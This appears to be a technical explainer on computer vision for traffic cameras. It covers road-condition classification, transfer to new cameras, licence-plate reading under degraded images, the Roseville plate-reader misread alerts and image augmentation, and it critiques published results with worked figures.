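New York State's transportation department has about 2,400 live traffic cameras, and its staff check the feeds manually to see which roads need ploughing. In *Machine Learning Detection of Road Surface Conditions*, Sutter, Sulia and colleagues (2025) aimed to automate this task. They labelled 21,653 images from 45 of the cameras as dry, wet, snow, severe snow, poor visibility or obstructed. They included dim images and distant views of the road because a working system would have to handle them.

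Each camera's images stayed together in one of six groups, with six to eight cameras per group. Each group served as the test set once, while the other five supplied the training and validation images. An image network first estimated the probability of each weather-related condition. A second model, a random forest, combined these probabilities with six values from a weather forecast, including temperature, snow depth and cloud cover. The random forest was trained on cameras absent from the image network's training data, so it could also learn when the network's estimates were unreliable.

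The image network alone was right 68.1% of the time on cameras held out for testing. Adding the forecast raised this to 80.2%, and combining five such models raised it to 81.5%. Almost all the errors (95.5%) were between neighbouring conditions, such as wet and snow.

Sutter and colleagues then repeated the training with a random split, in which every camera appeared in every group. These are the accuracies on the validation images:

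| Model | Random split | Whole cameras held out |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 80.8% | 69.1% |
| Images and forecast | 86.8% | 80.7% |
| Images and forecast, half the cameras | 86.7% | 77.5% |

The random split overstated the image network's accuracy on new cameras by almost 12 points. The gap was 6 points when the model was given the forecast, which does not depend on the camera's view. Part of the forecast's benefit may come from the labelling, though. The labellers also consulted weather observations for hard images, so the forecast gave the model information similar to what they had used.

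Removing half the cameras had almost no effect under the random split but lowered the score on unseen cameras by 3.2 points. An agency that relied on the random split would have concluded that labelling more sites was a waste of money. Low-quality cameras gained the most from the additional sites, 6.4 points compared with 1.8 for high-quality ones, but still scored lower overall, at 74.1% against 85.5%.

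These results concern road surfaces, which are part of the background, so vehicle detectors could transfer better or worse. The gap also depends on the images and the task. Sutter and colleagues cite an earlier study in Wyoming that reached at least 97% on its original cameras and about 95% on 300 images from new ones. That study had fewer categories and probably better images.

The team trained a separate network to detect obstructed views, because the weather forecast can't help with them. It had only 164 examples to train on, along with similar numbers of clear images. The network recognised 88.4% of the obstructed views and 97.8% of the clear ones. These figures may be slightly too high, because the team used the same images to decide when to stop training. In use, both models would process every image, and a warning from the obstruction network would mean that staff shouldn't trust the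 road condition reported for that camera.

False alarms could still outnumber real ones. The network wrongly flagged 1.7% of the full set of clear images. If obstructed views are as common across the state as in the labelled set (0.8%), one check of 2,400 cameras would correctly flag about 16 and wrongly flag about 40. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove some false alarms, but not those caused by a camera's permanent background.

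### Simulated viewpoints

A simulator can supply camera angles that an agency does not have. *2.5D Object Detection for Intelligent Roadside Infrastructure* describes a detector trained with 218,223 labelled images from 818 virtual cameras in the driving simulator CARLA. The researchers had only 3,915 real images, from 11 viewpoints.

The detector marks the area of road beneath each vehicle as a parallelogram in the image. It predicts the centre and the two front corners, then reflects the front corners through the centre to find the rear ones. This gives the vehicle's position and direction in the image without camera calibration, though converting them to real-world measurements still requires it.

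The team tested the detector on new images from seven familiar cameras, on an eighth camera that it had kept out of training, and on images of rain at night. The real training images from its own cameras showed only dry days. Some networks started from random weights and others from weights trained on Open Images, a large collection of general photographs. The table gives the mAP@50, with the average error in vehicle direction on the new camera in the last column:

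| Starting weights | Training images | Familiar cameras | New camera | Night rain | Direction error, new camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Real | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 18.9° |
| Random | Simulated, then real | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 3.4° |
| Open Images | Real | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 7.9° |
| Open Images | Simulated | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 3.9° |
| Open Images | Simulated, then real | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 3.5° |

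Training on either general photographs or simulated images raised the score on the new camera from 0.39 to 0.82, but training on both did not raise it further. Adding simulated images did halve the direction error of the network pretrained on Open Images. In night rain, the network trained on both scored well above those trained on either alone.

The new camera and the rain also caused different errors. For every 100 vehicles on familiar cameras, the best-trained network in the last row missed 4 and produced about 3 false detections. On the new camera it missed 15 and produced about 23 false detections, while in night rain it missed 26 and produced almost none. At most 15 of the false detections on the new camera can be misplaced outlines of missed vehicles. The rest were duplicates or marked something else, which would be expected if parts of the unfamiliar background resembled vehicles.

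One held-out camera from the same test area is a small sample. A model could score much lower on a camera in another city, with a different lens and different traffic.

Gawroński and Czajewski also trained on CARLA first and then on real roadside images, in their case from DAIR-V2X. They used the detector YOLO26 to find vehicles and a second network to predict the corners of each vehicle's base. Compared with taking the centre of the detector's box as the vehicle's position, this reduced the median error from 5.5 to 0.9 m for vehicles 40 to 80 m away, and from 8.7 to 1.8 m beyond 80 m.

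The centre of the box is a weak baseline because it lies about 0.75 m above the road for an ordinary car. Projecting that point onto the road from a camera on an 8 m pole places a car at 60 m about 6 m too far away. The errors also exclude the roughly 6% of vehicles that the detector missed or outlined badly.

Gawroński and Czajewski do not measure performance on new cameras. Their test images were separate from the training images but came from the same dataset, and they do not describe holding out any cameras. They warn that training on DAIR-V2X adapted the network strongly to that dataset's geometry and that accuracy may fall at very different camera angles.

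The detector results also show the limits of simulation. The average IoU between matched boxes and the labels was 0.80 for YOLO26 trained on everyday photographs, 0.54 after training on CARLA and 0.89 after further training on real roadside images. The 2.5D detector did much better with simulated images alone, perhaps because it was trained on far more of them and its developers altered them heavily during training.

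### Adding images from each new junction

An agency can avoid much of the transfer problem by labelling images from every site it uses. *Video Detector* (Şen, Gümüşkaya and Pazar, 2026) describes this practice at junctions in Istanbul. When a junction joins the system, staff collect images there in various conditions, label them and add them to a shared training set. They then retrain one model for all junctions, which is easier to maintain than a separate model for each.

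Şen and colleagues report up to 90% test accuracy, but they describe a split of 90% for training, 5% for validation and 5% for testing that holds out no junction. Their result therefore does not show how well the model works at a junction before staff have labelled images from it, or whether each added junction helps the model at the next one. The New York experiment with half the cameras is better evidence that added junctions help.

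A test on familiar cameras is appropriate for junctions already in the training set, provided that the test images come from later days. The 2.5D detector's score of 0.97 came from such a test. An agency that labels every site needs this kind of score to judge its existing cameras, and a score on held-out cameras to decide whether it can switch on a new camera before labelling any of its images.

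Sutter and colleagues labelled about 480 images per camera. Doing the same for all 2,400 cameras would be expensive, since it would mean labelling more than a million images. They could instead concentrate on low-quality cameras, where additional sites helped most.

A large shared dataset can also have too few examples of the road users at a particular junction. The Istanbul set has 275,530 labelled objects but only 328 bicycles, and a model for a junction beside a busy cycle path would need many more. Agencies also cannot always install the improved model. In Istanbul, regulatory and operational limits on updating traffic-signal controllers kept the real-time system on an older detector after better ones had become available.

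### Large pretrained and vision-language models

The results above partly support what some researchers hope, that models trained on very broad image collections will work at any site without local labels. Starting from Open Images more than doubled the 2.5D detector's score on the new camera, and YOLO26 trained on everyday photographs drew fairly accurate boxes on roadside images. But the 2.5D detector still scored 0.15 lower on the new camera than on familiar ones, and YOLO26 improved further with only a few hundred real roadside images. Both models are small by current standards, so larger ones may narrow the gap.

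Researchers have also tried vision-language models, which process images and text together, on roadside video. In *Observe Before You Alert*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) adapted Qwen3-VL-4B to warn drivers of danger from dashcam video. Every second, their system, VLAlert, stays silent, keeps observing or raises an alert. Without training it on roadside views, they tested it on 2,211 simulated crashes filmed by fixed roadside cameras.

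VLAlert raised an alert before the crash in 88.9% of the clips, on average 7.3 seconds ahead. But every clip contained a crash, so the test cannot measure false alarms, and a system that raised an alert every second would have scored 100%. The long warning time is also hard to interpret. The dashcam training labels include an alert only in the last five seconds before a crash, so some of the earlier alerts may have been false alarms that happened to precede one.

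False alarms were common on the dashcam videos, which included normal driving. VLAlert raised an alert in 88.4% of the dangerous videos, but only 18.8% of the seconds it flagged fell within the period when an alert was due. A roadside camera records ordinary traffic nearly all the time. A system that made one decision per second and wrongly raised an alert 1% of the time would produce 864 false alerts per camera per day, though grouping consecutive alerts would reduce the number.

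Wang and colleagues also tested Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model from 2025, without adapting it to the task. It raised an alert in only 2.1% of the roadside clips. On dashcam videos, where the researchers set an alert threshold for each model, it flagged 71% of the dangerous ones. Its poor roadside result may reflect how it chose between the three actions as much as what it could recognise. Newer and larger models could do much better.

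The roadside test changed the viewpoint, but its published results do not report clear images separately from dark, blurred or dirty ones. A more useful test would run the model on weeks of real video from cameras not used in its training, including footage shot at night, in rain and through dirty lenses, and count the missed crashes and the false alerts per day.

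## Number-plate reading under combined degradations

A number-plate reader finds the plate in the image, crops it and passes the crop to an optical character recognition (OCR) model, which outputs a string of characters. One wrong character can match the plate to the wrong vehicle, so researchers usually count a reading as correct only if every character matches.

### How tolerable faults combine

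A European plate is 52 cm wide, with strokes about 1 cm thick. A camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels records the plate as 52 pixels wide from 20 m away, so each stroke covers about one pixel. From 40 m, it covers half a pixel. A car crossing the frame at 50 km/h moves 1.4 cm during an exposure of a thousandth of a second, which smears each stroke by 1.4 pixels at 20 m.

Glare and dirt lower the contrast between the characters and their background, and compression can remove the contrast that remains. A typical video encoder describes each small block of pixels as a mixture of patterns, from smooth to finely striped, and rounds the strength of each pattern. For example, if the pattern that distinguishes a 9 from an 8 has a strength of 15 when the camera window is clean, an encoder that rounds to the nearest multiple of 20 stores it as 20. If dirt on the window blocks half the light,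 the strength falls to 7.5 and the encoder stores 0, so dirt and compression together erase a difference that would have survived either one alone.

Correcting one fault can also worsen another. Halving the exposure time to reduce blur weakens the pattern as much as the dirt did. The camera can amplify the signal to compensate, but this also amplifies the noise.

### From characters to whole plates

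If a plate reader gets 98% of characters right and its errors are independent, it reads a seven-character plate correctly about 87% of the time (0.98⁷). But errors are rarely independent, because blur or glare that spoils one character usually affects its neighbours.

Suppose nine plates in ten are clear and a plate reader gets 99.5% of their characters right, while the tenth is degraded and it gets 84.5% right. Average character accuracy is 98%. The plate reader gets every character right on 97% of the clear plates but only 31% of the degraded ones, or 90% overall. More plates are therefore read correctly when errors cluster than when the same number are spread evenly, but the failures are concentrated on particular cameras and hours.

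Wojcik, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *LPLC*, published figures that show this clustering. Their dataset has 10,210 images from hundreds of traffic-enforcement cameras in the Brazilian state of Paraná, with 12,687 labelled plates. One person sorted the plates into four classes of legibility:

- **perfect:** clear characters with no noticeable distortion;
- **good:** readable characters with some noise or distortion;
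- **poor:** distorted characters that a viewer can't recognise immediately;
- **illegible:** characters that nobody could recognise or confirm.

To confirm a doubtful transcription, the team looked up the plate in a vehicle database and checked whether the make, model and colour matched the car in the picture. The table shows how well the OCR model PARSeq-tiny read the plates. The last column is the character score raised to the seventh power:

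| Legibility | Plates | Characters correct | Whole plates correct | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 5,617 | 99.5% | 98.1% | 96.7% |
| Good | 3,641 | 98.4% | 92.3% | 89.3% |
| Poor | 1,825 | 93.8% | 72.3% | 63.8% |
| All three | 11,083 | 98.1% | 91.4% | 87.3% |

In every class, whole-plate accuracy was higher than it would have been if character errors were independent. Misread plates had about 1.6 wrong characters on average, compared with the 1.1 expected from independent errors.

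The 91.4% score excludes the 1,604 illegible plates. Counting them as failures lowers it to about 80%, which is closer to what a camera operator would get. The score may also be slightly inflated because the team used PARSeq-tiny to check its transcriptions.

A second model, GP_LPR, was trained on images taken at toll plazas. It read 66.8% of the plates correctly, and only 80.7% of the perfect ones, which had no visible degradation. Domain shift therefore probably caused many of the errors.

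### Legibility is different from image quality

A quality score for the whole image is a poor guide to whether a plate reading is trustworthy. A sharp, well-lit image can contain a plate too distant to read, a noisy one can contain a plate that is close and clear, and a single image can contain both readable and unreadable plates. The OCR model's confidence is not a safe guide either. Wojcik and colleagues found that wrong readings often came with high confidence, especially when only one or two characters were unclear.

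Of three image classifiers trained to predict the legibility class from the cropped plate, the best was a YOLO model, with an overall F1 score of 76.8%. It scored 88.4% on perfect plates but 59.4% on poor ones, and most of its errors were between neighbouring classes.

Many of these mistakes were errors in the labels. For a follow-up, *LPLCv2*, Wojcik, Machoski and colleagues (2026) reviewed the labels and changed 1,799 of them, or 14%. Almost half of the plates labelled illegible were relabelled poor once someone confirmed their text. The team also added images from two more days, bringing the dataset to 37,099 images and 41,487 plates from more than 700 cameras. The new labels mark rain and faulty cameras, including 3,690 images with a magenta tint from a corrupted red channel.

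The same ResNet-50 classifier improved with each change:

| Change | Overall F1 |
|---|---|
| Original dataset | 74.5% |
| Corrected labels | 84.4% |
| More training images | 88.7% |
| Extra weight on classes with more mistakes | 89.8% |

The label correction probably accounts for even more of the improvement. The F1 scores for the four classes at that stage average about 87% when weighted by the number of plates, so the published 84.4% looks too low. However, the reviewers used earlier classifiers' predictions to find suspect labels, which could have shifted the test labels towards answers that such models tend to give.

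The classifier did almost as well on new cameras, scoring 88.2% compared with 89.2% when the training and test sets shared cameras. In a similar comparison, the score in the earlier test on road conditions in New York fell by almost 12 points. The difference may be because a tightly cropped plate contains hardly any background to memorise. However, all the Brazilian cameras were in one state.

The classifier scored 96.7% when it only had to separate plates suitable for reading (perfect or good) from unsuitable ones (poor or illegible). On the original dataset, rejecting every poor plate would raise PARSeq-tiny's accuracy on the remaining readable plates from about 91% to 96%, but it would also discard about 1,300 correct readings. A toll operator might accept that loss, but an investigator looking for one car might prefer a doubtful reading to none.

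### Super-resolution and invented characters

Super-resolution networks enlarge a small image and fill in detail. They learn from pairs of small and large images of the same thing, adjusting their output until it resembles the large image. The added detail comes from the training images, so it shows what plates usually look like and can't restore information the camera failed to record.

Suppose a blurred character was an 8 in 60% of similar training examples and a 9 in the other 40%. The two differ mainly at the lower left, where the 8 has a dark stroke (pixel value 0) and the 9 has a white gap (255). A network trained to minimise the squared error outputs the average there, 0.4 × 255 = 102, a grey smudge. Many newer networks, like CycleGAN, also learn to produce realistic images. A grey smudge looks unrealistic, so such a network draws a crisp 8 instead. It will be wrong in 40% of such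 cases, and the image no longer shows that the character was ambiguous.

Nascimento, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios*, measured the benefit under favourable conditions. They filmed a road at a university in Paraná by day and collected 10,000 tracks, each following one vehicle. Every track has five small plate images from the far end of the vehicle's path and five larger ones from the near end. The small plates had a median width of 35 or 49 pixels, depending on the resolution of the video. The team trained super-resolution networks on some of the tracks and tested them on other vehicles at the same site, with GP_LPR as the reader:

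| Images given to the reader | All 7 characters correct | At least 5 correct |
|---|---|---|
| One large image | 85.2% | 99.8% |
| One small image | 2.2% | 20.1% |
| One small image, enlarged by LCDNet | 29.9% | 77.1% |
| Five small images, enlarged by LCDNet, with voting | 42.3% | 86.9% |

Voting takes the most common character at each position across the five readings. It works best when the frames have different faults. A plate moves across the picture, so a spot of dirt on the lens covers different characters in successive frames. Mud on the plate itself hides the same characters in every frame, so voting can't recover them. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different scores of 1.7%, 31.1% and 44.7% for the last three rows.)

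Partial readings are useful to an investigator who also knows a car's model and colour, but they would be dangerous in a system that issues fines automatically.

Results from artificially shrunken images are a poor guide to these gains. LPSRGAN, another super-resolution network, reached 93.9% on an artificial benchmark but 19.6% on the real small plates. Part of that gap may be because the plates were different and because Nascimento and colleagues had to rebuild the network from its published description.

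The benefit also disappeared when networks moved to new cameras without retraining. Wojcik and colleagues applied three super-resolution networks to the LPLC plates and compared GP_LPR's readings before and after. LCOFL-GAN comes from the same 2024 work as LCDNet:

| Network | Better | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-ESRGAN | 647 | 8,435 | 1,945 |
| LCOFL-GAN | 314 | 972 | 9,741 |
| LPSRGAN | 251 | 588 | 10,188 |

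Some enlarged images contained characters that were not in the originals. Real-ESRGAN, the least harmful of the three super-resolution models, worsened the readings of 4% of perfect plates but 59% of poor ones, where enhancement is most needed. An agency that uses super-resolution should therefore keep the original crop and show it to anyone who checks the reading.

### The 2026 competition on low-resolution plates

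Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) used the same camera for a much larger test in *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition*. They supplied 20,000 training tracks, each with five small and five large images. Half of the tracks came from the earlier dataset. They recorded the other half with the camera pointing in a different direction, and included footage taken in rain and at night. The test set had 3,000 tracks from this second view, each with only the five small images, and shared no vehicles with the training set.

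Of the 99 teams that submitted final results, the winner read 82.13% of the plates without error. Three others passed 80%, and the average was 61.3%. The organisers write that even the best earlier systems struggled to exceed 50% to 60% on real low-quality images. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because those systems were tested differently. The teams also had thousands of training tracks from the test camera's view, which would not be available for a newly installed camera.

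The winning team, from Korea University, trained a super-resolution network and an OCR model together. One copy of the system, the student, processed the small images, while a second copy, the teacher, processed shrunken versions of the large ones and guided the student's training. The team also covered strips of the training images to teach the system to handle partly hidden characters. To read a track, the team summed each possible character's scores over all five frames and averaged the results of three such systems.

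The third-placed team used no super-resolution. It ran four OCR models directly on the small images and chose each character by a vote across the 20 readings for each track. It scored 80.17%, 2 points below the winner. This suggests that the small images contained far more usable information than GP_LPR's 2.2% implied. Much of the benefit of super-resolution in the earlier test may have come from making the images more like those GP_LPR could already read.

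Some teams also used the fixed layouts of Brazilian plates. The older design has three letters followed by four digits, while the newer one has three letters, a digit, a letter and two digits. These layouts can rule out a B where only a digit is allowed, but they don't help distinguish an 8 from a 9.

The competition also measured the confidence gap, which is the average confidence of a team's correct readings minus that of its wrong ones. The gap was 6.67 points for the winner, 2.38 for the third-placed team and 20.47 for the sixth, which read 79.50% of plates correctly. Laroca and colleagues take a larger gap as a sign of better confidence estimates. But the gap is a crude measure, because a system that gave every correct reading a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.97 would separate them perfectly with a gap of just 2 points. An operator would learn more from the error rate among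 readings above a chosen confidence threshold.

### The Roseville alerts

Police in Roseville, California, have published one of the few checks of plate readings in daily use. Their system, which uses Flock Safety cameras, compares each reading with a hotlist of plates connected with stolen vehicles, felony warrants and other serious crimes, and sends an alert if it finds a match. The department examined 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles and classed 1,011 (71%) as misreads and 416 (29%) as correct matches. The alerts date from 2023 and 2024, according to Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026).

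None of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher first compares the picture with the listed plate and asks the agency that listed it whether the vehicle is still wanted. An officer must then see the actual plate and read it back to the dispatcher.

The police statement has only those two classes and gives no causes, so it doesn't show how many misreads came from glare, dirt or a steep camera angle. Press reports based on the department's records add some detail. Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026) mentions similar characters, blurry images and missed vehicles, although a missed vehicle can't have set off a false alert. According to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026), one driver's plate was misread at least six times, each time with a 9 read as an 8, and blur, a tree or a plate frame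 makes this mistake more likely. Blur can close the small gap that distinguishes a 9 from an 8, which would explain why the error always went the same way.

Flock replied that Roseville had asked for an unusual installation. The cameras film only the backs of vehicles, to avoid recording faces, and the company said they used older hardware and were mounted higher and farther from traffic than it recommends. This explanation is plausible, because doubling the distance halves a plate's width in pixels, and viewing a plate from 39° above makes it appear about a fifth shorter. But neither side has published a comparison with cameras installed as recommended.

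Flock said that performance had improved significantly, but the police disputed this. *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a blog post by the public-relations consultancy Red Banyan, reports that a police supervisor told Flock in April 2025 that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong.

### Why most alerts can be wrong when most readings are right

The 71% figure is the share of alerts that were wrong, but Techdirt's headline presents it as the share of plates that the cameras misread. The share of wrong alerts can be far higher than the share of misread plates because wanted vehicles are so rare.

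In a hypothetical example, a system reads one million plates, 100 of which belong to wanted vehicles. It misreads 2% of all plates, and 1% of the misread plates match one on the hotlist, so the 20,000 misreads produce 200 false alerts. The system correctly reads 98 of the 100 wanted vehicles' plates, producing 98 true alerts. About 67% of the 298 alerts are therefore false, even though the system reads 98% of plates correctly.

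The result depends on both the misread rate and the number of wanted vehicles:

| Misread rate | Wanted vehicles | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 2% | 100 | 200 | 98 | 67% |
| 4% | 100 | 400 | 96 | 81% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 200 | 980 | 17% |

If a dirty window raises the misread rate from 2% to 4%, officers get 200 more false alerts but lose only two true ones. False alerts are easy to notice, but a review of alerts alone can't count the missed vehicles, because they don't trigger any. Missed vehicles were also a problem for Roseville's police, who, according to Techdirt, were frustrated partly because cameras failed to produce records when officers needed them.

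Calculating a misread rate from the Roseville figures requires two more numbers, the total number of readings and the share of misreads that match the hotlist. If the cameras had made 20 million readings and 0.1% of misreads had matched, the 1,011 false alerts would imply a misread rate of about 5%. If 1% had matched, the rate would be about 0.5%. Repeated errors also complicate the calculation, because a car whose plate looks like a listed one can set off an alert every time it passes.

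Flock's own figures don't establish how often its cameras read a whole plate correctly. Flock says they read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions. If errors were independent, 96% would mean that only 75% of seven-character plates were entirely correct. Red Banyan notes that Flock has also said 93 plates in 100 are read correctly. Both figures could be true if the errors were concentrated in a few plates, but at exactly 96%, misread plates would have to average four wrong characters each, compared with 1.6 in the Brazilian data. The two figures may come from different measurements.

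An alert can also be wrong when the camera has read the plate correctly, and a better lens or OCR model would not prevent such errors. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) reports 161 alerts that officers confirmed as accurate matches before finding that the vehicles were not stolen. Another 337 alerts led to the recovery of stolen vehicles. All of these alerts came from cameras in police cars over two months in 2025.

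An agency could measure the misread rate directly by checking a random sample of all readings by hand. If 20 of 1,000 were wrong, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3% to 3.1%. Flock Safety's *A Guide to Benchmarking Fixed LPR Solutions* advises buyers to test how legible plates are by day, at night, in different weather and in glare. If the agency recorded those conditions for each sampled reading, along with the plate's width in pixels and the date of the last lens cleaning, it would have the causes that the Roseville review left out. It would need a separate video count of passing vehicles to find the plates that the system never read.

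## Training on degraded images

A vision model can learn to cope with blur, darkness or dirt if its training images contain them. Real degraded images are scarce and hard to label, so developers usually use software to alter clean, labelled images, which is called augmentation. Augmentation can teach a model to use the information left in a degraded image, but it cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded.

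### Averaging the loss over random changes

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels. With augmentation, the network minimises the expected loss over random changes to each image:

minimise over θ: E_(x,y) E_z [ L( f_θ( G(x, z) ), y ) ]

Here x is a clean image and y its labels. G is the software that alters the image, and z is a random setting, such as the length and direction of a blur. f_θ is the network with weights θ, L is the loss, and E is the average. The software draws a new z each time it loads an image. If it rotates or shifts the image, it must also move the bounding boxes.

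Suppose the software leaves 60% of the images clean, blurs 30% and adds mud to 10%, and the average losses on the three groups are 0.2, 0.5 and 2.3. The expected loss is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.50. The muddy images contribute 0.23, almost half, so training pushes the network strongly to improve on them. But if the mud hides the vehicles completely, the network can only lower this loss by guessing.

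A stricter version replaces the average over z with the maximum, so the network trains on the most harmful change within a set severity. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, compared the two on small images of traffic signs with artificial snow and rain. Their strictest method searched for a harmful change by adjusting z in ten steps for every image, which made training much slower. At the highest test severity, it was no more accurate in snow than training with a single random draw of z, but in rain it reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 66.1% for the random draw.

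Both of those rain scores came from training at severity 2. Training at severity 5 gave at most 62.8%, even though the test was also at severity 5. But in snow, training at severity 5 raised some methods' scores by 2 to 3 points. Because the strongest setting is not always the best, developers need to compare training severities for each corruption.

### The main kinds of augmentation

Each kind imitates some degradations better than others:

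| Augmentation | Closest degradation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness change | Wrong exposure | Affects the whole image, unlike glare |
| Blur | Camera shake or poor focus | Often has the same strength everywhere |
| Random erasing | Mud, or a post in front of a car | Has hard edges and scatters no light |
| Copy-paste | One vehicle hiding another | Can put objects in impossible places |
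| AugMix | None in particular | Combines several simple changes |
| Injected camera failures | Dirt, ice, a broken lens or sensor faults | Repeats a limited set of patterns |

To change the brightness, the software multiplies every pixel value by a random factor and caps the result at 255. A factor of 1.5 turns values of 100 and 120 into 150 and 180, so the edge between them remains. The same factor turns 180 and 220 both into 255, which removes the edge and imitates saturation. The software adds motion blur as in the robustness tests, by averaging pixels along a line, and imitates poor focus by averaging them over a disc.

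Random erasing covers a randomly placed rectangle with a plain colour or noise, and Cutout works in nearly the same way. When a car's wheels are sometimes hidden, the network has to learn to recognise the car from its roof and windows too. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) lists robustness to partial occlusion among the benefits of this kind of method. But the size of the rectangle matters in traffic images. A 60 × 60 pixel rectangle covers at most a fifth of a 200 × 90 pixel car, but it can completely hide a distant 12 × 8 pixel car and leave a label for a car that is no longer visible, as a faulty day-to-night translation can.

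Copy-paste cuts a labelled object out of one image, pastes it into another and adds a box for it. The software should delete the boxes of any objects that the pasted one hides completely. WALT made the images more realistic by pasting each cut-out back where a fixed camera had filmed it. Other methods add artificial dirt or turn daytime images into night-time ones with image-translation networks.

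AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *AugMix*, mixes several altered copies of an image:

1. The software makes three copies and applies one to three random operations to each, such as a rotation, a shift or a reduction in the number of brightness levels.
2. It averages the copies with random weights that add up to 1.
3. It mixes this average with the original as m · original + (1 − m) · average, where m is a random number between 0 and 1.
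4. It repeats the process to make a second mixed image.

A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable, and mixing limits this because part of the original usually remains visible. Training then adds a consistency loss, which penalises the network for giving different predictions for the original and the two mixed images:

total loss = L(p₀, y) + λ · (1/3) · [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)]

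p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the class probabilities that the network predicts for the three images, and M is their average. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the network must choose between car and truck and gives "car" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. M is then 0.8 for "car", and the average of the three KL terms is 0.06. If all three predictions agreed, it would be zero.

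Hendrycks and colleagues excluded from AugMix, their augmentation method, every operation that overlapped with the test corruptions. On small photographs with 15 types of corruption, AugMix cut the average error of four networks from 29.0% to 12.5%. Cutout, which covers part of each training image, raised the error slightly, to 30.2%. This is unsurprising because most of the corruptions alter the whole image.

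AugMix's mixed images may do little good without the consistency loss. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues left it out and trained directly on the clean and mixed images. In the strongest rain, the network recognised only 29.7% of the signs, compared with 57.9% for a network trained without augmentation. They did not test the full method, so the missing loss is only a likely cause. AugMix was also at a disadvantage against the methods that scored 66.1% and 70.2%, because those used a generator trained to imitate the weather effects.

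### Camera failures injected into images of traffic signs

Generic image augmentations leave out many faults of real cameras. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) listed how each part of a vehicle camera, from the lens to the image processor, could fail and what the resulting image would look like. They also published software that simulates these failures.

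Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023), in *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, used 13 of these failures for training. They included dirt, rain, ice, condensation, a broken lens, blur, wrong brightness, dead pixels and missing noise reduction. Most had several versions, such as 36 patterns of dirt, which made 103 altered copies of every image. The team trained three networks (AlexNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV2) on traffic signs from Germany, Italy and Belgium, with and without the altered copies. These are the results of the best network for each dataset on clean images:

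| Dataset | Clean test images | Errors without altered copies | Errors with altered copies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (GTSRB) | 12,570 | 82 | 0 | 99.4% → 100% |
| Italian (DITS) | 1,159 | 46 | 9 | 96.0% → 99.2% |
| Belgian (BelgiumTSC) | 2,505 | 7 | 3 | 99.7% → 99.9% |

The gains on altered images were larger. With the worst dirt pattern, MobileNetV2 recognised 74% of the Italian signs after training on clean images and 96% after training on clean and dirty ones. Under strong noise, InceptionV3 did no better than random guessing on the German signs, while the networks trained on all the failures generally stayed above 90% at noise levels below 1 on the study's scale. Ice remained difficult because it sometimes covered much of the sign. With the worst ice pattern, even the best network trained on all the failures recognised 89.4% of the Italian signs.

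The comparison is biased towards augmentation in two ways. All the networks made ten passes through their training images, but the augmented sets were 104 times as large, so the networks that used them had 104 times as much training. The augmented images also had the same patterns of dirt, ice and broken glass as the test images, so these networks were tested on patterns they had already been trained on, though on other signs.

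The extra training may explain much of the improvement on clean images. Atif and colleagues also trained MobileNetV2 on clean images of Italian signs plus images with one type of failure at a time. Adding broken-lens images raised accuracy on clean signs by 3.2 points and adding dirt raised it by 3.0, almost as much as the 3.3 points from adding all 13 failures together. Dirt and broken lenses had the most versions of any failure, so they added the most training.

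Atif and colleagues suggest using the method for security cameras and number-plate reading, but they tested it only on cropped images of signs. A roadside detector must also find small vehicles in a wide scene, where a patch of dirt can hide a whole car instead of part of a sign.

### Does training on one corruption help with another?

Early results were discouraging. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort photographs into 16 categories. A network trained on images with salt-and-pepper noise (random pixels turned black or white) did little better than guessing on images with uniform noise (a random amount added to every pixel), although the two look similar to people.

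Training on a variety of image types was not enough to make networks reliable on unfamiliar noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight image types each, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. These networks were right 11% to 14% of the time on the noise they had not seen, compared with about 6% for guessing and more than 70% for a network trained on that noise.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that the benefit depends on how closely the training changes resemble the test corruption. They passed altered images through a network and recorded how much each alteration changed the values in its last hidden layer. The distance between an augmentation and a corruption was then

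distance = min_a ‖ f(a) − average of f(c) ‖

Here f(a) is the change caused by one random sample of the augmentation, and f(c) the change caused by one sample of the corruption. The formula uses the closest sample because a network can learn from a small share of similar images, even if the rest are very different. Mintun and colleagues tested 512 combinations of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the network's error was above 0.6, where 1 would mean the two always rise together.

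Training on shifted images helped with motion blur, while training on colour changes did not. The software sometimes overlaid several shifted copies of an image, which looks like the smear from a moving camera. An augmentation can therefore prepare a network for a test corruption even if developers have removed that corruption from the training software.

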